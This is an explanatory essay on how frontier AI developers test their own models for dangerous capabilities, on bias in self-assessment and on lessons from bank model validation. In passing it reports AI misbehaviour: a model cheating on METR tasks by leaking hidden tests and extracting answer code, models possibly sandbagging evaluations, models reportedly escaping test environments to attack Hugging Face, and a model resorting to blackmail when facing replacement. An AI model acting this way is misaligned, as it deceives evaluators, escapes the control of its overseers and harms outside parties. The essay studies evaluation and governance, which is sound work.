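# Separating model evaluation from model development inside frontier AI developers

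## How frontier AI developers test their own models for danger

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, so developers test for such abilities before release. The tests are usually called dangerous-capability evaluations, and their results help a company decide whether to add safeguards, hold the model back or launch it. The company's own staff run most of the tests, and the company earns money when the model is released.

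Separating model evaluation from model development means assigning jobs, managers and information so that the people who judge how dangerous a model is neither built it nor gain from releasing it. Banks do something similar for their quantitative models, and researchers have proposed that AI developers borrow from the same tradition of corporate risk management. Where separation would matter depends on what happens to a model between training and launch.

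### From training run to release

Much of the public detail comes from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' practices. The account is the industry's own and combines the practices of different developers, so it is better evidence of what developers consider normal than of what any one of them did with a particular model.

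A company about to train the successor to its best model might first have evaluators and researchers judge together whether the new model is likely to be a large step up, since some developers let models below a set amount of training computation skip testing for danger. The training team, which builds and trains the model, would then start the run and save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. Quick automated tests on the checkpoints give early warning. A sudden jump in an area related to risk is a reason to test more closely and perhaps to tighten security while training continues. A score well below expectation also deserves attention, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

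The team training a model wants it to be capable and ready on time. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, noted that the people who develop a model often run the checkpoint tests themselves, and that a separate team may test it before launch with questions the developers have not seen.

When the model is nearly finished, it goes to the evaluation team, the employees who design, run or interpret the dangerous-capability evaluations. For biological weapons, they might begin by comparing its scores on biology benchmarks with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, they test it for particular skills, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. Specialists think that lacking these skills stops most would-be attackers. The most demanding method is a trial in which novices attempt a safe stand-in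 for part of an attack, some with the model's help and some with only ordinary online sources. The benchmark comparison takes days, and the skill tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The trials cost so much that developers may not repeat them for every model.

A score depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that a test can establish that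 a model is able to do something, but failure is weak evidence that it is unable. A low score may therefore mean that the model is harmless or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation, and the evaluation team is often best placed to know which. To elicit a model's full ability, the team wants time, computing power and a version of the model that does not refuse its requests.

The team then compares its results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model reaches one such threshold if it gives people with basic technical training enough meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat. No test score can directly establish that help is "meaningful", so OpenAI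 sets proxy scores in advance, adds evidence such as expert opinion and experts' own attempts to draw out harmful behaviour, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. It also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

The developer records its findings in a written report, along with the safeguards and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Senior executives usually then decide whether to launch the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes decision-makers who can stop a launch, have the standing to weigh safety against the company's other priorities, and formally accept any remaining risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

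Product leadership, the executives responsible for releasing models and for the revenue they bring, has the clearest interest in a launch. The board of directors is responsible for overseeing risk and wants to know how large it is. But its outside members work part-time and, as Schuett stressed, learn about the risks largely from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

### Why the testing stays in-house

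The first practical reason for a developer to test its own models is access. Testers learn most when they can work with the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and retrain it to bring out a dangerous skill. They also learn more from versions that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators may need such advantages to find dangerous abilities before attackers do, and that they lose this advantage once the weights leak.

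Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, so developers limit who has access to them. Each outside tester with deep access adds to the risk of a leak. OpenAI lists encryption, detailed logging and approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights.

Speed is another reason to test internally. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. Even a two-week test takes up a noticeable part of that time, and newcomers need longer because they have to learn the company's systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that internal teams know their own systems and development process in depth. The Forum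 speaks for the companies that outsiders would be checking, so it has a stake in how they are judged, though it does grant that they bring independent methods and specialist knowledge.

All of this supports keeping testers inside the company, but they don't need to report to the executive who wants to launch the model.

### What separation can mean

The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from their model development teams. That settles who does the work and leaves open the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and promotion and receive their findings. "Separate" could describe any of these arrangements:

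- An engineer who did not train the model runs the tests, but tester and trainer belong to one team and have the same boss.
- The evaluators form their own team, whose head reports to the executive in charge of research or of product.
- The evaluators' chain of managers runs outside research and product, for example through a chief risk officer, and meets the other chains only at the chief executive.
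- The head of the team reports to the board of directors, which can hear a finding that management would rather not pass on.

A company can also separate the people who assess a model from the people who make decisions about it, whatever the reporting line. The Forum presents this as an option that lets technical experts judge safety without being directly subject to project pressures. The separation helps less if the decision-makers also set the assessors' pay. Some developers add reviewers who challenge the evaluation team's methods and conclusions without rerunning the tests. This provides a second opinion inside the company but does not determine whom the reviewers work for.

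Developers can also hire outside evaluators. METR, a non-profit research organisation that has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, does not depend on either company's managers for promotion. However, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) points out that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may keep sensitive research from them, and that they typically see only a snapshot. An employee with a protected reporting line could follow a model for months. The paper treats outside scrutiny as a complement to internal scrutiny rather than a substitute for it.

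### The three lines model

Large companies in other industries have a standard scheme for such choices, the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who take a risk, those who oversee it, and internal auditors who check both. At a bank that issues mortgages, the first line is the loan officers and their managers, who decide who gets a mortgage and are answerable for the loans that go bad. The second line is a risk department, which helps them set lending rules, monitors how the loans perform and challenges assumptions about, say, house prices. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the loan officers follow the rules and whether the risk department's challenges change anything, and report their findings to the board. The auditors are useful to directors because, unlike the loan officers and the risk department, they are not part of management.

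Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also reviewed the standard criticisms, including that risk departments are too close to the people making the profits and come to share their outlook. These departments may also not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Where several people are in charge of a risk, each may assume that another is handling it. Schuett judged that these faults do not invalidate the scheme as a whole, and that how a company implements it probably matters more than its formal structure.

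An evaluation team does not have an obvious place in this scheme. Schuett gave the first line the job of estimating how likely and how severe a risk is, with research leads at smaller laboratories and product managers at big technology companies carrying the lowest level of responsibility. That would make dangerous-capability evaluations part of building the model responsibly and put evaluators in the first line with the developers. But they could also belong in the second line, because they bring specialist knowledge and may have to tell the training team that its model is more dangerous than it thought. Schuett considered giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams but generally advised against it. He noted that such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, though this describes habits in 2022 more than an objection in principle.

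The third line, internal audit, is the most independent place for evaluators, but the hardest to reconcile with their daily work. Schuett allowed that internal auditors might examine a model directly or hire experts to attack it. Gomez and colleagues include in the auditors' possible remit whether dangerous-capability evaluations reflect a model's real behaviour. However, internal auditors are supposed to stay out of the company's core operations. A team that helps pick which training runs to watch, runs the tests that every launch needs and advises on safeguards is closely involved in those operations, so if it moved to the third line it would end up auditing its own work. It is probably cleaner to leave the routine tests in the first or second line and have internal audit check how the team ran them. The evaluators would still be within management, so even a company with good auditors would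 have to decide whom they report to.

### Schuett's two proposals

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, first proposed in a 2022 paper that AI companies adopt the whole three lines model. Big technology companies already had internal auditors, who mostly ignored the harm AI might do to society, so he suggested that some of these auditors specialise in AI. Research laboratories such as OpenAI usually had no internal auditors and would need to create a team, or at least give one person the job. He expected that companies would find risks nobody was managing and notice safety practices that worked only on paper, and that boards would get information that had not passed through the executives. He called the discussion theoretical and dependent on "abstract plausibility considerations".

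The 2023 paper narrowed the request to internal audit. Schuett defined this as a distinct function, independent of senior management, that evaluates a company's risk management and reports directly to the board, though people also use the phrase for any check a company makes on itself. An in-house evaluation team is not internal audit in Schuett's sense. In his account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

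Much of the argument concerned evaluations. Developers might fail to test for some capability, laboratory results might not carry over to the real world, and a model might one day deceive its testers. People under pressure to release a model might also play down an alarming result, knowingly or not. Schuett wanted internal auditors to sit in on discussions of results and challenge biased interpretations. He also wanted them to check whether the company was following its published safety framework, and to give employees a way to raise concerns outside management.

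He wrote that, based on public information, frontier developers did not seem to have such a function. That description fits the stand-alone laboratories better than Google DeepMind. Its parent company, Alphabet, had internal auditors according to his earlier account, though apparently none were assigned to this kind of risk.

One of the three limits Schuett conceded is that internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thought that auditors who found flaws in its methods might have added weeks or months. But he argued that delay can also benefit the developer, and pointed to the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weaker than it looks, because an audit of dangerous-capability evaluations would have had no reason to catch those mistakes.

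Reporting to the board helps make internal auditors independent but does not guarantee it, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Schuett conceded that staying independent is a continuing struggle for every internal audit function. As a partial remedy, he recommended outside auditors, independent red teams (experts hired to attack a system) and ethics boards, and he thought that regulation would eventually have to follow.

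The last limit on internal audit is the auditors' ability, since few candidates know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggested training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues took up his proposal for an internal audit function and worked out how a developer might staff and schedule it. They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists as needed. They judge that audits of the models themselves give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but are also the most expensive, go out of date fastest and need the scarcest experts. A developer would presumably want many of those experts on its evaluation team.

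## How testing one's own model can bias the result

An evaluation team can make a dangerous model look safe without falsifying anything. Every test involves choices with more than one defensible answer, and a team whose boss wants a launch may make each one in favor of launching while sincerely believing it is being reasonable. This is self-assessment bias, a systematic error that arises because the assessor made what is being assessed or gains from a particular finding. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, count such conflicts of interest among the main difficulties in deciding who should develop AI evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe companies as "grading their own homework", a practice they say has a poor record in many other industries.

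### Where a preference can enter

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice break into a power company's network. Its evaluation team gives the model a set of practice hacking tasks, and the developer has decided that a score of 50% or more means the model has reached the capability threshold.

The team first has to decide which attacks to worry about and which tasks should represent them. The model may do badly if the tasks require it to discover unknown software flaws, but well if they require it to use published flaws against poorly maintained systems, which is probably what a novice would try. Both sets test hacking, and someone keen to launch might sincerely believe the harder one is more rigorous. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but real attacks are not drawn from a set. Single-prompt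 tests are quicker to run, but they may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, where a user can reframe a request repeatedly. Anthropic argued this in a November 2026 paper, which Sweta Kumari (2026) describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

A company can drop a whole category of threat from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised its framework in April 2025. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but dropping a threat also removes a possible obstacle to a launch, and outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which consideration weighed more.

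The choice of which model version to test can also bias the result. Testing an early checkpoint helps keep the release on schedule, but later training may add ability. A version trained to refuse harmful requests may fail hacking tasks that it could otherwise do. According to the *o3-mini system card*, the report that accompanied the model's release in early 2025, OpenAI ran its red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants on a near-final checkpoint, and all other tests on the final version. OpenAI judged that the checkpoint results still held for the released model, which had received small amounts of further training. That judgment looks reasonable, but the company was making it about its own product. Anthropic tested more versions of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, mentions test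 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse.

Elicitation probably leaves the most room for bias. Engineers can spend a day or a month building tools for the model, allow it one attempt at each task or fifty, and retrain it for hacking or leave it as it is. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 asked the model to speed up a piece of low-level computer code. With the standard tools it achieved a 190-fold speed-up, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online reference page. With an experimental set of tools it reached 427-fold, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the system card. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental tools. In this case Anthropic's own staff did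 the extra work and published the higher figure.

Scoring requires judgment. The model might get into the practice network through a bug in the testing software instead of the flaw that the testers planted. A strict marker would record a failure because the model did not do the task, while another would record a success because hackers also look for unplanned ways in. The team also has to decide how to score refusals, partial successes and attempts that ran out of time. Counting all of them as failures is simple and consistent, and it lowers the score.

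The team must also decide when to stop testing, and Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. A team might look for a bug after an alarming score of 54% but stop after a reassuring 46%. Even if the bugs it finds are real, a team that checks alarming results harder than reassuring ones will correct the mistakes that raised the score and leave in place the ones that lowered it.

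Someone then has to judge whether the score crosses the threshold. If the model scores 53%, the team can point out that a real attack would be harder because the practice network had no human defenders. It is also true that a real attacker would have more time, but people who want to launch the model will find the first argument easier to remember. There is even more room for interpretation when a model reaches the top of the tests, because they can no longer measure how capable it is. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research ability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic therefore based its finding mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. They knew the work the model would have to do, but their employer wanted to release it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 1*, thought that Anthropic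 had chosen the right level of safeguards but that its system for choosing had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

The last choice is what to publish. A team that has run the hacking tasks under several conditions may describe only one. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. *Audit Cards* (2025) analyzed existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the testers' conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model. Some omissions are sensible. Anthropic removed passages from a public report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought would help people misuse the model, along with commercially sensitive ones, but let its internal stress-testing team, other technical staff and some outside reviewers see them. However, the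 company decides what counts as sensitive. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of the details that a report on dangerous-capability evaluations should contain. A developer that followed such a checklist would have less freedom to leave out unfavorable details.

### Why a weak effort looks like safety

Careless testing usually favors the developer in dangerous-capability evaluations, whereas with most products it is as likely to hurt the maker as to help it. A tester who makes little effort to elicit a model's capabilities usually gets a low score, and a low score permits a launch. The developer can then report, accurately and reassuringly, that the model solved few hacking tasks. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people who want to release a model may be slower to ask whether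 they could have tried harder.

When developers advertise a model's general ability, they have the opposite incentive, to look for the prompts that suit it best. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an older example involving PaLM, a Google model. Asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its answers, but it often made PaLM's worse. Someone relying on Google's announcement could therefore conclude that PaLM was better than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, though people now think it was worse for most purposes. The article cautions that exaggerated claims need not involve deliberate deception, since measuring a model's performance is hard. For the same reason, developers can understate a model's ability without intending to deceive when a low score is the flattering one.

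Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic put too little effort into elicitation and so underestimated their models. He also complained that the companies often reported strong results in biology and hacking without explaining why these results indicated safety, and that they shared too little for outsiders to judge how bad the problem was. The missing information also limits his own argument, because he relied on the same reports.

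Clearer evidence of bias would be a case in which outsiders got more out of a model than its developer had. GPT-4 Turbo comes close, because its hacking score jumped when other researchers gave it better tools. But the low score came from the benchmark's creators, not from OpenAI's assessment of its own model. The case shows that competent people can miss most of what a model can do, but it isn't evidence about whether a financial interest made them miss it. Better cases are hard to find, partly because outside testers usually have less access and less time than the developer's own staff.

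### Five reasonable set-ups

To see how far these choices can move a result, suppose the team in the invented hacking test could use any of five set-ups, with different tools, tasks or scoring rules, and an expert could defend each one. Each set-up's score varies independently, following a bell curve with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The threshold is still 50%, so the model's average score is slightly above it.

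A team that picks one set-up in advance will get a score below 50% about 34% of the time, because 50 is 0.4 standard deviations below 52. If it runs all five and reports the lowest, the model stays under the threshold when at least one score is below 50%. The chance that all five scores are above 50% is 0.655 to the fifth power, or about 12%, so the lowest score is below 50% about 88% of the time. On average, the lowest score is about 46%.

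| What the team reports | Average reported score | Chance of a score below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One set-up chosen in advance | 52% | 34% |
| The average of all five | 52% | 19% |
| The lowest of the five | 46% | 88% |
| The highest of the five | 58% | under 1% |

The team could report the lowest of the five scores without inventing a number, and could give a respectable reason for preferring that set-up. Even two set-ups are enough to bias the result. If the team's practice is to assume that something went wrong whenever the first score is over the threshold, and to try a second set-up, its chance of getting at least one score below 50% rises from 34% to 57%.

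Scores from real set-ups are unlikely to be independent, because the set-ups test the same model and often share tasks. This dependence weakens the effect but does not remove it. If the correlation between any two of the five scores were 0.5, the lowest score would average about 48% and fall below the threshold roughly 70% of the time.

The best way to combine the five scores also depends on why they differ. If they differ by chance, their average is the best estimate. But if some set-ups draw out more of the model's ability, the highest score is closest to what a determined attacker could achieve, and averaging it with weaker attempts would understate the danger. A promise to "use all the evidence" is therefore worth little unless the company also says beforehand how it will combine the scores.

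### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, the outside testing organisation, encountered a much wider spread in June 2026 than the one in the invented example. It was measuring the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

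GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbade. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts and to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

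METR could defend any of the three choices. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, so it makes sense to count the attempt as a failure. But someone worried about hacking might reply that a model that can get at a test's hidden answers has shown the very skill that worries them. Leaving the attempts out avoids this argument but discards all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 5 to 40 hours for the first figure and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the second, and METR considered none of the numbers robust.

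METR still had to judge how dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol was. It concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well have been right, but the measurement designed for the question had not settled it.

METR does not sell GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published all three results, so the episode is evidence that a careful tester has a lot of discretion, not that METR used it in a biased way. An in-house team with the same data might have reported only the 11.3-hour result and correctly said that it followed its usual method. Even METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked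 any that depended on non-public information.

### Reports of pressure on testing

Most public accounts of pressure on testers concern OpenAI, and several come from anonymous employees. OpenAI may press its testers harder than its competitors do, or its staff may simply talk to journalists more.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a May launch date. Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* quotes one person familiar with the matter, who complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the person said. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees. A member of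 the testing team said that practice runs had left enough time to finish the tests, but that the schedule had been squeezed and the team had afterwards resolved not to do it again.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the new o3 model. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Outsource Accelerator quotes one tester from the report, who called the rush "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also pointed to automation, which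 can make a shorter test as good as a longer one.

The Financial Times report is more telling on elicitation. OpenAI had committed to testing specially retrained versions of its models for misuse such as making biological weapons, but the newspaper reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. In its report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that a retrained GPT-4o could solve one biological task, but it gave no such result for newer models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that the company might therefore be underestimating the worst risks. OpenAI replied that no standard required this kind of retraining and that it documented its practices openly. If Adler was right, this is an example of the asymmetry, because OpenAI left out an expensive test that might have raised the score. The newspaper's report does not establish that OpenAI left it out because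 it wanted to launch.

The strongest documentary evidence is in the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which describes emails in which two employees told executives that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and other organisations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in the article that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had since slowed some development. The Times had seen the messages, which makes its account firmer than one that relies on memory, though it is also suing OpenAI over copyright. The emails are evidence that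 executives put a release date ahead of a warning about monitoring and security, but not that any score came out too low.

Madison Mills's November 2026 article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's account of the article. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". These fears and promises concern future decisions, so they add little evidence about how the companies have tested their models so far.

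In nearly all of these accounts, the employees who objected were those close to the testing. This fits poorly with the simplest theory of self-assessment bias, in which evaluators come to want what their bosses want. The pressure in these reports came from deadlines and missing resources, and it could weaken a test even when the people running it were determined to be honest.

### Conflict of interest, haste and honest error

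Testers who are rushed do less elicitation and tend to get lower scores, whatever result they hope for. Honest mistakes in setting up the tools also tend to lower scores. This makes conflict of interest hard to detect from results alone. In many fields, errors that consistently favour the company would be a sign of bias, but here carelessness and lack of time also tend to produce errors in the company's favour.

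Testers with no stake in a launch can also be rushed. *AI company employees complain of stress from psychological pressure* (Kommersant, 2026, in Russian) summarises a Financial Times report that several employees of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models, went on sick leave because of stress. The report attributed the stress to a tight testing schedule and fears about the technology itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. These testers were independent, but the developer's launch date still set their deadline, so the developer's interests could affect their work. Having evaluators report to someone else would therefore not help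 much if the people they used to report to still controlled the testing schedule.

Shared assumptions cause a different kind of error. Colleagues who have read the same papers and used the same tools may all overlook the same kind of attack, even if they work in separate departments and none of them cares when the model launches. AI graders could make this worse. Anthropic used its earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search 1,000 transcripts from the danger tests of Opus 4.6 for signs that Opus was refusing or deliberately underperforming, and researchers reviewed the transcripts it flagged. This let Anthropic check far more transcripts than people could have read in the time, but a type of underperformance that Sonnet 4.5 could not recognise would have been missed unless someone noticed it by other means. Mowshowitz complained that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude,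 with little or no human supervision.

The science of AI evaluation is immature, which would limit even a fully independent evaluator. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Isolating the effect of the conflict of interest would require comparing teams with equal time, skill and access but different bosses. Researchers have come closer to doing this with banks and auditors than with AI developers.

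### Reasons to overstate the danger

Evaluators can also overestimate a model's dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this a "false positive" and say that more time and context reduce both overestimates and underestimates. An alarming finding brings attention to the researchers who made it, and may even help the company advertise how powerful its model is.

Critics made this charge about an Anthropic study in which a model resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most press coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, wrote that it was easy to steer models towards a "headline-grabbing result". Researchers who run such tests answered that extreme examples help identify real dangers because they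 show what a model will do in specific circumstances, even if they don't prove it would do the same in ordinary use. That defence holds for claims about what is possible, but it is weaker when a company or newspaper turns the result into a claim about how a model usually behaves.

Choosing among the five set-ups can also overstate a model's risk. If a model averages 48%, just under the threshold, an evaluator who wants to raise the alarm and reports only the highest of the five scores will find it over the threshold 88% of the time. Hiring people who lean towards caution would therefore not make the score more accurate, although a company might reasonably prefer to overstate the risk where the possible harm is a biological attack.

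Developers have reasons not to understate a model's danger. If a company declares a model safe and the model then helps someone carry out an attack, the company may lose customers and face lawsuits and new regulation. This incentive fits OpenAI's policy of sometimes treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It also fits the company's decision in September 2026, reported by the New York Times, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns.

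OpenAI gave up a product launch because of that decision, so it is good evidence that in-house warnings can override commercial interests. But the decision came after the attack on Hugging Face had drawn worldwide attention, when ignoring another warning would have been unusually damaging to the company. When public attention is lower, the harm from understating a danger is uncertain, may not come for years and falls partly on people outside the company, while the revenue from a launch begins at once. An executive who gives slightly less weight to the future, or who thinks a rival will release a similar model anyway, could still prefer the lower danger score.

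## How banks separate model validation from model development

Banks also have to judge risks that they would profit from underrating. A bank earns interest on its loans, so its lending staff gain when a borrower looks safe, and the bank uses its own statistical models to estimate how safe the borrower is. Regulators therefore expect someone other than the developers to check these models, a job known as model validation. American regulators have mostly described what good validation involves, while European law also limits whom validators may work alongside and report to.

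### What a bank model is

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the American approach in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the letter that accompanied it. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates.

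Suppose a bank lends to small businesses and wants to know how likely each one is to default, or fail to repay, within a year. Its model has three parts. The input part takes in facts about the borrower, such as its debts and missed payments, along with the modellers' assumptions. The processing part turns these into a probability. A very simple version might first compute a score, z:

z = −4 + 2 × (debt ÷ annual revenue) + 0.7 × (payments missed in the past year)

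It would then convert the score into a probability of default, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). A firm that owes half its annual revenue and has missed no payments gets a score of −3 and a default probability of about 5%. With two missed payments, the probability would be about 17%. The developers choose the numbers in the formula to fit the bank's records of who repaid. Finally, the reporting part turns the probabilities into something staff can use, such as a grade for the loan officer and a forecast of total losses for managers.

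An AI developer's model is the product it sells, whereas a bank's credit model estimates the risk of its product, the loan. The bank uses the estimate to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. In the European Union, a bank with its supervisor's permission can also use such estimates to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) it must hold. A model that underestimates risk therefore lets such a bank make more loans and hold less capital against them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) governs how supervisors assess these models. In its preamble, the Commission observed that people who make or renew loans typically lean towards better ratings because they want to sell more.

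The Federal Reserve and OCC describe two ways a loan-default model can do harm. It may contain an error, such as bad data or a faulty formula, or the bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a model built from loans to restaurants could produce badly wrong forecasts for construction firms even if every calculation were correct.

### A default model from development to audit

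The developers begin by stating what the model is for. They then choose which past loans and which facts about borrowers to use, and fit the formula. The Federal Reserve and OCC stressed how much of this work depends on judgment. Suppose the bank has fifteen years of records, two of them from a recession. The average default probability might be 3% with the recession years included and 2% without them. The developers could defend leaving out the recession years, perhaps by pointing out that the bank has since tightened its lending rules, but the lower figure also lets the bank lend more.

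The developers test the model as they build it, including on extreme inputs, and document their choices. In its June 2026 guide to internal models, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, expects this documentation to be good enough for a qualified outsider to understand the model and rebuild it. Without such documentation, validators might never learn that the developers had left out the recession.

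The American guidance divides validation into three parts. One of them, the evaluation of conceptual soundness, takes place mostly before the bank uses the model. Validators examine whether the design makes sense, whether the data resemble the bank's actual borrowers, and whether another method would give a different answer. In the example, they would ask why two years were missing and rerun the model with those years included. They would also change the inputs slightly to see how much the result changed. If a 1% rise in a firm's debt moved its default probability from 5% to 15%, the model would probably be unstable.

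The bank then decides whether to approve the model. The model's owner, typically the business unit that will use it, is responsible for its performance and for making sure it has been validated. But the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted risk-control staff to have authority to restrict a model's use. Those staff might approve this one only for loans under $500,000 until the developers deal with the missing years. A European bank that wants to use the model to calculate its capital must also get its supervisor's permission.

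Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as data from a credit bureau. They also study overrides, in which a loan officer replaces the model's answer with a personal judgment. If officers override the model often, or if their judgments are consistently more accurate than its forecasts, the bank probably needs to revise it. Overrides also give lending staff a way to improve a borrower's rating, so European supervisors check that someone independent of those staff has approved the final rating.

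The remaining part of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's forecasts with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, so the bank expected 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years, and 260 would be far outside that range. But defaults aren't independent, because a weak economy hurts many borrowers at once, so anyone attached to the model could blame the 260 defaults on a bad year.

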